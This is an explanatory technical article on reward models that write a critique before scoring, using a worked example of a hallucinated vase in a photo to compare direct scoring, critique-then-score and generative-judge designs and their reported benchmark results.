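# Critique-then-score reward models and the detection of visual hallucinations

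## Reward models, preference pairs and visual hallucinations

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's response and rates the response's quality, usually with a number. Developers use this score in place of a human rating because people are too slow and too expensive to rate every response that a system produces in training. Traditional reward models output the score directly. Others first write a critique, a short evaluation of the response in ordinary language, and then compute the score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The critique is meant to make the score more accurate and give people something they can check. For systems that answer questions about images, one test is whether the critique helps the reward model catch answers that describe things the image does not contain. Experiments on this have given conflicting results.

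Suppose a photograph shows a laptop on a kitchen table, with two white cups to the left of the laptop. A user asks what is on the table, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) produces two answers. Answer A is "A laptop, with two white cups to its left." Answer B is "A laptop, with two white cups to its left and a vase of flowers behind it." There is no vase in the photograph, so a person who checks it marks A as the better answer. The prompt, the two answers and that mark make up a preference pair. In *VL-RewardBench*, a test set for reward models that handle images, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) write such a pair as (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the image with the question, y_w the winning response and y_l the losing one. A reward model ranks this pair correctly if it scores A above B, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

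The vase is a visual hallucination, a statement in a response that the image does not support. Naming an object that is not there is only one type of hallucination. "Two red cups" would be an attribute error, "three white cups" a count error, and "two white cups to its right" a relation error, since the cups exist but the answer misplaces them.

Object errors are the most common kind, but estimates of their share vary. For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rewrite every false segment in a vision-language model's responses to about 1,400 prompts. Of the corrected segments, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions. Li and colleagues tagged 895 of their pairs by type of error and found that 59.3% concerned object existence, 7.7% attributes and 6.7% counting. Another 20.6% were labelled "recognition", which combines wrong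 positions with misread text, scenes and faces, so relation errors have no separate figure. These pairs had also been filtered to keep only those that several small models judged wrongly, so the percentages describe hard cases rather than typical output. *FGAIF* (2024) uses separate reward models for object, attribute and relation errors.

How annotators produce a pair affects what a reward model can learn from it. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a better and a worse response into the behaviour people prefer, shallow features that happen to accompany it (such as certain words), and random variation in phrasing. Because their annotators rewrote only the false segments, the original and corrected responses differ almost nowhere else. Answers A and B come close to this ideal, but B is also longer. Without using the photograph, a reward model that has learned to score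 short answers higher will rank the pair correctly, and one that has learned to score long, detailed answers higher will rank it wrongly.

### From labels to scores

The standard way to train a scoring function on such labels rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, write it out. If r_w is the score of the winning response and r_l the score of the losing one, the probability that a rater prefers the winner is

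P = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.4 and answer B a score of 0.4, the margin is 1.0. The probability P is then σ(1.0), or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 with natural logarithms. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. If the answer with the vase scored higher by the same margin, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. The slope of the loss has magnitude 1 − P, which is 0.27 for the correct ranking and 0.73 for the reversed one, so training pushes the scores almost three times as hard when the ranking is wrong.

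The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. For this reason, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the objective as a constraint on relative rewards alone. A score of 1.4 means little until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same question.

The loss also contains no information about the vase. The label records that A is better but not why, so the reward model has to learn from many such labels that mentioning absent objects matters. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) regard this as a waste of information, because their annotators wrote down reasons for their rankings and a standard reward model can't use them. Training a model to write critiques is partly an attempt to use those reasons.

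The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N selection. A system generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the system returns the response with the highest score. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, tried this with N from 2 to 16. Selection leaves the generating model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, used reinforcement learning with their reward model to fine-tune a vision-language model. Mistakes in the scores are more serious in reinforcement learning, since a reward model that overrates responses with invented vases will train a system to invent more of them. Developers also use the scores to filter or label machine-generated responses for training, or to give some preference pairs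 more weight than others. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues give more weight to pairs with a larger margin between their two scores. They do this within direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes the generating model on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop.

### Three designs and their names

| Design | Input | Output | Text written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring model | Prompt and one response | A number | None |
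| Critique-then-score model | Prompt and one response | A number | A critique of the response, before the number |
| Generative judge | Prompt and, in most cases, two responses | A verdict in text, such as "1" or "2" | The verdict, with or without reasoning before it |

Given the photograph and answer B, a direct scoring model returns only a score, 0.4. It is fast, but nobody can tell from the score whether the vase affected it. A critique-then-score model might first write that answer B is right about the laptop and the cups but that the table has no vase, then return its score. To do both, it keeps the part of the language model that generates text and adds a scoring head, a small network that turns the model's internal state into a number. A generative judge has no scoring head. It usually receives A and B together and names the better one.

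Generative judges vary widely in how much they write. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in their survey of designs for *BaseReward*. R1-Reward writes out its reasoning before it answers "1" or "2", while the judge for the vision-language model Seed-1.5-VL writes only the digit. A digit alone gives no margin, so a weighting scheme like the one in *MM-RLHF* could not use it directly.

Some models don't fit into a single row of the table. Liu and colleagues describe GenRM, which writes out a check of a mathematical answer and then uses the probability of a word such as "Yes" as its score. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) have a separate language model write critiques, which the reward model receives as extra input.

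Papers name these models inconsistently, so the names are a poor guide to how the models work. Liu and colleagues class critique-then-score models as a special type of "generative" reward model with scalar outputs. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls them "semi-scalar", and *BaseReward* calls them "critic-based". *EnGRICH* (2026) uses "generative" for models that write a critique and then choose between A and B, which makes them generative judges. LLaVA-Critic, despite its name, is also a generative judge, and Li and colleagues test it as one. In reinforcement learning, "critic" has long meant a network that estimates future reward without writing a critique.

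The name "Critic-RM" refers to two different models. Yu, Chen and colleagues gave it to a method for text that first circulated in 2024. Their model writes its own critiques, and a filter keeps the training examples where the scores that accompany the critiques agree with the human preference label. In *BaseReward*, the row labelled "Critic-RM (MM-RLHF)" reports results for a reimplementation of the image reward model from *MM-RLHF*, for which GPT-4o wrote the training critiques. A poor result in that row is no evidence against the text method, which uses different critiques and never handled images.

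### Whether writing helps with the image

Writing a critique gives a reward model more computation before it scores a response. A direct scoring model has only a single forward pass, one run of the input through the layers of the network. Ankner and colleagues argue that this limits the model, because all its reasoning about the response has to happen implicitly within that pass. A model that writes a critique runs another pass for every token (a word or piece of a word), and each pass can build on the text so far. For answer B, the critique could take the claims one at a time: the laptop, the number of cups, their colour, their position and the vase. Critiques seem to help on text, where Ankner and colleagues found that their critique-then-score models ranked pairs more accurately than direct scoring models at both of the sizes they trained.

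The argument applies less clearly to images. A typical vision-language model encodes the image once, as a set of vectors, and every later step works from those vectors. If the encoding lost the details that distinguish a vase from a bright patch of wallpaper, a longer critique would do little to help. The extra computation would help if the vectors contain those details but a single pass fails to use them.

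Li and colleagues found evidence that judges are weaker at perception than at reasoning. The judges they tested misjudged more than 67% of pairs that depended on the existence or recognition of something in the image, against 41.8% of reasoning pairs. In one example, a question about the details of a restroom, Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all misjudged the answers. The gap in error rates probably exaggerates the difference, because the hallucination pairs had passed the filter that kept cases small models get wrong, while the reasoning pairs came from a separate procedure without that filter. The judges also date from 2024, and later models may well do better on both kinds of pairs.

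A critique can also make the score less accurate than it would be without one. For example, if the critique wrongly states that answer B "correctly mentions the vase", the scoring head receives that error as part of its input. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues warn that a poorly trained critic can become a bottleneck for the whole reward model.

A correct ranking also does not prove that the critique was sound. Random guessing between two answers is right half the time, and a judge can pick A because A is shorter, yet write a critique that complains about tone. Some recent work therefore grades the critique separately from the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a model's critique with human critiques of the same responses, and computes both the share of the model's points that match a human point and the share of human points that the model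 recovers. *EnGRICH* uses a similar check, in which GPT-5.5 turns human feedback into a checklist and matches the critique's claims to it one by one. For the kitchen photograph, such a check would test whether the critique of answer B mentions that the vase is not there.

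## How the model writes a critique and turns it into a score

A critique-then-score model has one trunk and two heads. The trunk is the stack of layers that processes the image and the text. At every token it produces an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The language-modelling head turns a state into a probability for each possible next token, which lets the model write. The scoring head turns a state into one number. Developers of a direct scoring model usually replace the language-modelling head with a scoring head. Ankner and colleagues keep the language-modelling head and add a scoring head alongside it. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues do the same for images, starting from the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

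### One evaluation, step by step

Take answer B about the kitchen photograph: "A laptop, with two white cups to its left and a vase of flowers behind it." The table has no vase. Write x for the photograph together with the question, y for the answer and c for the critique. The model then works as follows:

1. The photograph, the question and answer B go into the trunk as one sequence, the photograph as a series of vectors and the rest as tokens.
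2. The language-modelling head gives a probability for every possible first token of the critique. The model draws one, adds it to the sequence and runs the trunk again to get the next, until it draws a token that marks the end. The result is a critique c, sampled from the distribution p(c | x, y).
3. The scoring head takes the trunk's state at the end of the whole sequence and returns the score r(x, y, c).

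The scoring head uses the last state because each position in the sequence can use information only from the positions before it. A state from the end of answer B would contain nothing from the critique, which comes later. In Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues place a special token after the critique and compute the reward at that token.

To rank the pair, the model repeats all three steps for answer A. It processes each answer separately, so when it critiques B, it has to catch the vase without seeing that A doesn't mention one.

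The score can depend heavily on which critique the model samples in step 2. The scores in this table are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Answer | Critique | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | "The laptop is there, with two white cups to its left. No errors." | 1.5 |
| B, first run | "The laptop and the cups are right, but there is no vase on the table." | −0.7 |
| B, second run | "Accurate and detailed. It covers the laptop, the cups and the vase." | 1.9 |

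After the first critique of B, the margin in favour of A is 1.5 − (−0.7) = 2.2, and the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers A is σ(2.2), or 0.90. After the second, the margin is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40, so the model ranks the pair wrongly. The two runs use the same photograph, answers and model parameters, and differ only in the sampled text.

The table assumes that the score agrees with the critique, but the architecture does not guarantee this. The scoring head uses the last state, which also depends on the photograph and the answer, so it could give B a low score despite a favourable critique, or learn to ignore critiques altogether. The critique may therefore not be the reason for the score.

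Some evidence suggests that the head uses the text. When Zhang and colleagues gave their image reward model human critiques at scoring time in place of its own, its accuracy on 170 test pairs rose from 0.85 to 0.93. This gain probably overstates what a better critic would add. The human annotators had compared several responses to each question and supplied the rankings used as labels, so their critiques may have revealed the correct order.

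### Why the written text could help

A direct scoring model compares the answer with the photograph. When the trunk processes the word "vase" in answer B, the position of that word can take in information from the image vectors through attention, which lets one position draw on earlier ones. The last position can then collect the results for the vase, the cups and the laptop. These comparisons run in parallel, so a long answer is not a problem in itself.

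The trunk's depth limits how much sequential computation can go into the final state. If the trunk has 32 layers, the final state comes from at most 32 layers of computation in sequence, however complicated the judgement. The model has to finish comparing "vase" with the photograph early enough for the remaining layers to combine the result with everything else and produce a score.

Writing a critique first removes the limit of a single pass through the trunk's 32 layers. If the critique contains the words "there is no vase", those tokens go back into the trunk's first layer, and every later position can attend to them in all 32 layers. A 100-token critique therefore allows a chain of more than 3,200 layers between the photograph and the score. Putting the finding into words also makes scoring easier to learn. The scoring head has to associate statements about absent objects with low scores,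 and the trunk has already processed many such sentences in its original training on text. Relatedly, Ankner and colleagues note that a classic reward model never uses its language-modelling head.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from school arithmetic. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes out Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it prices the two at $8 instead of $16. A direct scoring model gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A model that first wrote out a check of each step calculated the correct $16 and gave the solution a probability of 0.0015.

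The developers chose this example to show off their method, so it is weak evidence of how often writing makes such a difference. It is also an easy case in one respect, because everything the check needed was in the wording of the problem, and the model could refer back to the word "each" at any point. A check for the vase also depends on the image vectors.

### The critique as a latent variable

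The same step that adds computation also adds chance. Yu and colleagues describe this by treating the critique as a latent variable, a quantity that does not appear in the preference data but comes between the response and the preference. If c_w is a critique of the winning response y_w and c_l a critique of the losing response y_l, the probability that a rater prefers the winner is a sum over all possible critiques of both:

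P(y_w beats y_l | x) = Σ P(y_w beats y_l | x, c_w, c_l) · p(c_w | x, y_w) · p(c_l | x, y_l)

The first factor in each term is the Bradley-Terry probability for one pair of critiques, σ(r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l)). The other two factors are the probabilities that the model writes those critiques. The sum is a weighted average in which likely critiques count for more.

This sum has too many terms to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. In practice, the model draws one critique for each response and uses the resulting probability as a one-sample estimate of the sum.

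The kitchen example shows how rough such an estimate can be. Suppose 80% of the critiques the model might write about answer B are like the first one in the table and 20% are like the second, and every critique of A leads to a score of 1.5. The sum is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80. A single run returns either 0.90 or 0.40, and the results average 0.80 over many runs. A developer who scores the pair only once will therefore get the wrong ranking one time in five.

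Developers can remove the randomness by having the model always pick the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The model then writes the same critique of answer B every time. This makes the score repeatable but no more reliable, since that critique may be the one that misses the vase.

A developer can also draw several critiques and average the scores, as Ankner and colleagues do in some of their tests. This estimates a slightly different quantity from the sum above. The mean score of answer B is 0.8 × (−0.7) + 0.2 × 1.9 = −0.18, which puts A ahead by 1.68 and gives a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.80. They differ because the sigmoid is not linear, so the probability at the average margin is not the average of the probabilities.

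Averaging only helps if the model sometimes flags the vase. If every possible critique of answer B praises it, the sum itself is 0.40, and so is the average of a thousand samples. Yu and colleagues allow for this by starting from an unknown ideal distribution of critiques and substituting the model's own. The difference between the two is an error that training the critic is meant to reduce, since sampling cannot.

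### Where the number comes from

In Critique-out-Loud, Critic-RM and MM-RLHF-Reward, the image reward model from *MM-RLHF*, a separate head produces the score. This head can output any real number, so two responses rarely tie exactly and the size of the difference between their scores is informative, though a single score means little by itself.

Generative verifiers such as GenRM do without the extra head. After the model has written its check c, the developers append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and take the probability of the token "Yes" as the score:

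r(x, y, c) = p(Yes | x, y, c, question)

This score lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted without comparing the answer to another. If the developers leave out the written check, c, the same formula gives a verifier that gives its verdict immediately. Zhang and colleagues train both versions in *Generative Verifiers*, so the role of the check is easy to isolate.

One of their harder examples shows how much the written checks can vary. The problem asks for the slope and intercept of a line, and the proposed solution makes an algebra error that gives an intercept of −23/2 instead of −13. The direct scoring model gave this solution 0.827. The verifier found the error in the check that the developers print, but its score was 0.438, just below one half. By default this score is an average over 32 separately sampled checks. If each check ended in a near-certain "Yes" or "No", about 14 of the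 32 accepted the wrong answer, and a developer who sampled only one would have had close to an even chance of missing the error.

The question "Is the answer correct?" suits arithmetic better than descriptions of images. Answer B is wrong only about the vase, and whether that makes it "correct" depends on how strict the question is meant to be. Yu and colleagues raise a similar objection, that the method is built for checking mathematics and is hard to apply to subjective tasks with no single right answer. A narrower question, such as whether the answer mentions anything not in the photograph, would avoid some of this difficulty.

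In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues fine-tune LLaVA-OneVision to write its score as text, along with its reasons. The resulting model has no scoring head either, and it doesn't use token probabilities as its scores. In one training example, the prompt asks for a rating from 0 to 100 of a caption for a photograph of a small train in a park. The target text says that the caption gets the four red cars right but wrongly describes the train as moving, and ends with "Final Score: 85".

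Written scores are easy to read, but they are coarse, and a judge can give the same score too often. Xiong and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision, before they trained it as a critic, often gave a fixed score of 6 on MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination. A judge that gives 6 to both kitchen answers can't rank them. After training, the scores were more spread out and closer to those of GPT-4o, which had supplied the training judgements.

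When a model writes its scores as text, the order of the text also matters. A language model produces each token from the ones before it, so reasons can influence a score only if they come first. LLaVA-Critic follows whatever order the prompt asks for. In the train example, the reasons come before the score of 85. For a photograph of a beach, the prompt asks for the scores on the first line and an explanation underneath, so the explanation may be accurate but can't affect the scores.

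### Judging one answer or comparing two

LLaVA-Critic can also compare two answers and judge which is better or whether they are tied. For the same photograph of the train, one caption describes six cars and the other describes four. The target text first states that the second caption is better, then explains that the train has four cars. Because the verdict comes before the reasons, this format does not test whether writing a critique first improves the judgement. R1-Reward, by contrast, writes its reasoning before its verdict.

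Seeing both answers makes some hallucinations much easier to catch. Kitchen answers A and B are identical except for the words "and a vase of flowers behind it". A model that sees both can find this difference from the text alone and then check the photograph for the vase. A model that sees only B has to check every claim in it.

Comparing two captions can also hide an error they share. Both train captions say that the train is travelling, but it is standing still. The critique of the single caption mentions this error, while the comparison of the two leaves it out. The omission does not harm the ranking, since both captions make the same mistake, but a developer checking whether the better caption was free of hallucinations would have learned more from the critique of that caption alone. Seeing both answers also helps less when they differ in many places, because the text no longer points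 to a single disputed detail.

When a model compares two responses at a time, its verdicts must be converted into a score for each response. Xiong and colleagues have LLaVA-Critic compare every pair of responses in both orders, because its verdict can depend on which one comes first. They then add up how far each response comes out ahead or behind. Five responses require 20 comparisons, whereas a model that scores responses one at a time needs five runs.

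Training a model to rate single responses seems to help it compare responses too. The LLaVA-Critic dataset contains about 73,000 examples in which the model rates one response (pointwise data) and about 40,000 in which it compares two (pairwise data). In the paper's supplement, Xiong, Wang and colleagues train the 7B model on different parts of this dataset and test each version on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human judgements about responses to images.

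| Training data | Accuracy on pairs, without ties | Accuracy on pairs, with ties | Correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic training | 55.0% | 42.6% | 0.151 |
| Single responses only | 66.4% | 54.3% | 0.311 |
| Pairs only | 65.9% | 54.1% | 0.249 |
| Both, without tied pairs | 68.3% | 55.2% | 0.312 |
| Both, with tied pairs | 68.9% | 55.6% | 0.314 |

The model trained only on single responses did as well on pairs as the model trained only on pairs, since the difference of half a percentage point is small enough to be noise. The model trained on pairs did worse at rating single responses, with a correlation of 0.249 against 0.311. Xiong and colleagues argue that this is because a relative ranking contains no absolute judgement. The amount of data may also contribute, since the single-response set is almost twice as large. Training on both kinds of data gave the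 best results on all three measures, although the correlation was barely higher than with single responses alone.

All of these training sets include written reasons, so the experiment does not isolate what the reasons contribute. Any comparison between a direct scoring model and a judge like R1-Reward has a similar problem, because the judge writes before it decides and also sees both answers. If the judge catches the vase and the direct scoring model doesn't, its reasoning may have helped, but so may seeing answer A. A critique-then-score model is a cleaner test of the effect of writing because, like a direct scoring model, it sees one answer at a time.

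## Learning to critique from humans, stronger models and the model's own text

Preference pairs contain no critiques. The label on the kitchen pair records only that answer A is better than answer B, without mentioning a vase. A developer who wants a reward model to write "there is no vase on the table" has to get example critiques elsewhere. Human annotators or a stronger language model can write them, or the reward model can write its own and train on the good ones. The main methods come from text-only work of 2024. *MM-RLHF* applied the idea to images in 2025, but its experiment on the value of critiques is small, so the text results still matter for judging that value.

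### Two losses for one model

Critique-out-Loud, Critic-RM and MM-RLHF-Reward all train on a sum of two losses. Take a pair with winning response y_w and losing response y_l, and let c_w and c_l be critiques of them. The sum is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l)) − λ · [log p(c_w | x, y_w) + log p(c_l | x, y_l)]

The first term is the Bradley-Terry ranking loss, with scores that now depend on the critiques. The second term is the usual language-model training loss on the critiques, which is small when the model gives each critique token a high probability.

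The weight λ matters because the two terms differ in size. If the model gives every token of a 20-token critique a probability of 0.5, the critique adds 20 × 0.69 = 13.9 to the loss, while a ranking loss with equal scores is 0.69. Training code often averages over tokens to reduce this imbalance. Ankner and colleagues try several values of λ, while Zhang and colleagues add the two losses without weighting them in *MM-RLHF*.

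Both losses change the trunk, but the ranking loss can't improve the critiques directly. The critiques are fixed text during a training step, so this loss only changes how the model uses them. If the model learns to point out invented objects such as vases, it learns this mostly by imitating critiques that do so. The quality of the example critiques therefore matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward a critique for leading to the right verdict.

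For Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues derive the sum from their latent-variable formula. The exact loss for a pair is −log P, where P averages over all possible critiques. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound:

−log P ≤ mean of −log P(y_w beats y_l | x, c_w, c_l) + D_w + D_l

The mean is over critiques the model writes. D_w and D_l are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how far the model's critiques of each response are from an ideal distribution. They equal zero when the two distributions match. In the kitchen example P was 0.80, so −log P is 0.22. The ranking loss is 0.11 after a critique that catches the vase and 0.91 after one that praises it. The weighted mean is 0.27, slightly above the exact value of 0.22.

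The ideal distribution in this bound is not available in practice, so Yu and colleagues substitute a few critiques they selected for quality. They also reverse the divergence, because the original direction can make a model write almost the same critique every time. These changes turn the divergence into the ordinary critique loss, but the sum may no longer be an upper bound.

### Critique-out-Loud: a stronger model as teacher

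Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public collections, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each prompt twice. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, picked the better answer and wrote a critique of each. Training then had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the teacher's critiques, using the critique loss alone.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every response in the training set, and replace the teacher's critiques with these.
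3. Add a scoring head and train the whole model on the joint loss, with the self-generated critiques.

They tested the critique models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 text preference pairs covering ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning. These models beat direct scoring models built on the same base models by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The critique models led in every category, and the 8B critique model beat the 70B direct scoring model in chat and safety.

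The gain may not come entirely from writing a critique at scoring time. The 405B model supplied both the labels and the critiques, so the critique models learned something about the reasons behind the labels during training, while the direct scoring models were trained only on the labels. The main comparison therefore changes both the training data and whether the model writes a critique before scoring.

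### Why the teacher's critiques are bad for the scoring head

Step 2 replaces the 405B teacher's critiques with those of the much smaller reward model. Ankner and colleagues tested whether this was necessary by training the scoring head on the teacher's critiques instead, though the model still had to use its own at test time. Average accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B. This left the 8B model about one point below a model that scores directly, without writing a critique. The 70B model kept about half its gain over direct scoring.

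They attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. The scoring head is trained on critiques from a strong model, which are mostly right. In use, it receives critiques from a weaker model, which are wrong more often, and it has not learned to discount the wrong ones.

This can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose the critiques of a pair favour the correct answer with probability p. If the scoring head had no other information, the margin that minimises the expected ranking loss would be log(p / (1 − p)). This margin is 4.6 when critiques are right 99% of the time and 1.4 when they are right 80% of the time.

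Now suppose the photograph gives independent evidence for answer A worth a margin of 2.0, but the critiques wrongly favour answer B because one of them praises the vase. A head trained on the 99% critiques computes 2.0 − 4.6 = −2.6 and ranks B first. A head trained on the 80% critiques computes 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 and ranks A first. The numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever the training critiques are more reliable than the ones the model will write.

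The drop was smaller at 70B, which fits this account because a 70B model's critiques are probably closer to the 405B teacher's. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The mismatch at the scoring head is the most likely cause of the drop, but the ablation did not isolate it because the text that the model imitated in the final step also changed.

### When a separate model writes the critiques

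This mismatch doesn't arise in the setup that Ye and colleagues tested, because a separate language model writes the critiques for both the training and test pairs, and the reward model only reads them. Ye and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 human-labelled pairs with critiques from six models. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, for two of the starting models and for the weakest and strongest critics.

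| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B, base version | None | 20 | 64 | 60 | 55 |
| LLaMA2-7B, base version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 57 | 49 | 39 | 43 |
| LLaMA2-7B, base version | GPT-4 Turbo | 25 | 70 | 63 | 75 |
| Command R, 35B | None | 39 | 74 | 75 | 90 |
| Command R, 35B | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 34 | 72 | 65 | 75 |
| Command R, 35B | GPT-4 Turbo | 38 | 82 | 74 | 87 |

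Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the small base model's accuracy on reasoning from 55% to 75%. Critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43%, and also reduced accuracy on safety and harder chat. Training and testing used the same critic, so a mismatch between them can't explain the harm. The critiques were probably bad enough to mislead the reward model. The effect on chat was the opposite, but most chat scores in the table are below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues also found this base model sensitive to training settings.

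The results are less encouraging for critiques in general with Command R, which its developers had already trained on a large amount of preference data. All six critics, including GPT-4 Turbo, lowered its accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning. Its accuracy improved only on harder chat, with four of the six critics.

Ye and colleagues also varied the number of training pairs for a 35B reward model. Critiques from Command R+, a 103B model, helped most at 5,000 to 50,000 pairs, and most of the advantage was gone by 200,000. They estimate that one pair with good critiques is as useful as about 40 ordinary pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques did better than 200,000 without critiques. The estimate doesn't account for running the external critic, which this design needs for every response it scores.

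### Critic-RM: the model's own critiques, filtered

The strongest models have no stronger model to learn from, so Yu and colleagues have Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the same model they train into the reward model, write ten critiques of each response. Each critique comes with a score from 1 to 10, which they use only to filter the training data.

Yu and colleagues' filter keeps a pair only if the ten critiques of the winning response have a higher mean score than the ten critiques of the losing one. Individual bad critiques can still get through, because answer B may have a low mean even if eight critiques catch the vase and two praise it. A second stage deals with these bad critiques. The model either summarises the ten critiques into new ones or rates each critique and keeps the best two.

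They also vary the loss weights during training, with λ for the critique loss and 1 − λ for the ranking loss. In the first of two epochs (passes through the data), λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, λ falls linearly from 1 to 0.1. They use this schedule because critique writing benefits from training on varied examples, whereas reward models tend to overfit if they learn to rank the same pairs more than once. A constant weight and the reverse order, with ranking first, both gave lower accuracy.

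Yu and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same data and the same 70B model, so theirs is the most useful text comparison. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

| Share of training data | Direct scoring | Critique-out-Loud | Critic-RM, summarised critiques | Critic-RM, ranked critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81.5 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| 30% | 83.6 | 86.9 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
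| 50% | 85.9 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

The main reported gain for Critic-RM is 3.7% to 7.3%. The 3.7% is a relative improvement over direct scoring, from 86.4 to 89.6, or 3.2 points. The ranked version gains 4.1 points. The 7.3% comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B, used as a judge without special training for the task.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Critique-out-Loud gained only 1.2 points over direct scoring on the full data, far less than the 5.84 points that Ankner and colleagues reported at the same model size. One difference is that Yu and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, while Ankner and colleagues used a base model. On 10% of the data, the gain was 4.4 points. This fits Ye and colleagues' results, where critiques helped most when the reward model had little else to learn from.

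Some of Critic-RM's remaining advantage may not come from critiques, since Yu and colleagues found that removing noisy pairs also improved an ordinary direct scoring model. Most of the gain on the full data came from safety, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to more than 94%. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5 points on harder chat and by one to three points on reasoning, but fell slightly on ordinary chat. The safety gain may not carry over to visual hallucinations, because deciding whether a model should have refused a request is very different from checking whether a photograph contains a vase.

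The filter would also be a problem for images. If the starting model can't detect that the table has no vase, its critiques will praise answer B for the extra detail, B will get the higher mean score, and the filter will remove the pair. Training would then lack the examples that could correct the model's perception.

A reward model can agree with the label and still give an unsound critique. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the prompt asks about a time "when you had to make a difficult decision", and both answers invent a story about working as a project manager. Critic-RM gives the preferred answer 0.97 and the other 0.07. Its critique of the second answer calls the story "hypothetical or fictional", which is equally true of the first. The checklist in *EnGRICH* is a stricter test than agreement with the label. Each item can match only one claim in a critique, so a model can't gain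 by repeating a point.

### MM-RLHF-Reward: human reasons for images

Zhang and colleagues began by having more than 50 annotators spend two months judging model responses to about 30,000 questions about images and videos, with several responses to each question. The annotators scored every response for helpfulness, ethics and faithfulness to the image, including its objects, attributes and relations. They wrote a short reason for each score, then ranked the responses and explained the ranking. This produced more than 120,000 preference pairs.

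The annotators' reasons were accurate but brief, and Zhang and colleagues found that training on them directly barely improved the reward model. They had GPT-4o expand each reason into a fuller critique and told it to keep the strengths and weaknesses the annotator named and to avoid speculation. Their prompt template includes the question, the answer and the annotator's comment, but not the image. If the annotator wrote only "there is no vase", GPT-4o could explain at length why that matters, but any further detail about the image would be a guess.

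The reward model then trains on the joint loss, with the expanded reasons as reference critiques. During training, the scoring head also takes these reference critiques as input, a practice known as teacher forcing. After training, the head uses critiques that the model generates itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared four versions on a test set from their own data. Each cell lists pairwise accuracy first, then the share of questions for which the model ranked every pair of responses correctly.

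| Version | Multiple choice | Long answers | Short answers | Safety | Video | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critique | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| Trained on human reasons | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.57 |
| Trained on expanded reasons | 0.93 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.67 |
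| Expanded reasons, reference critique supplied at test | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.87 |

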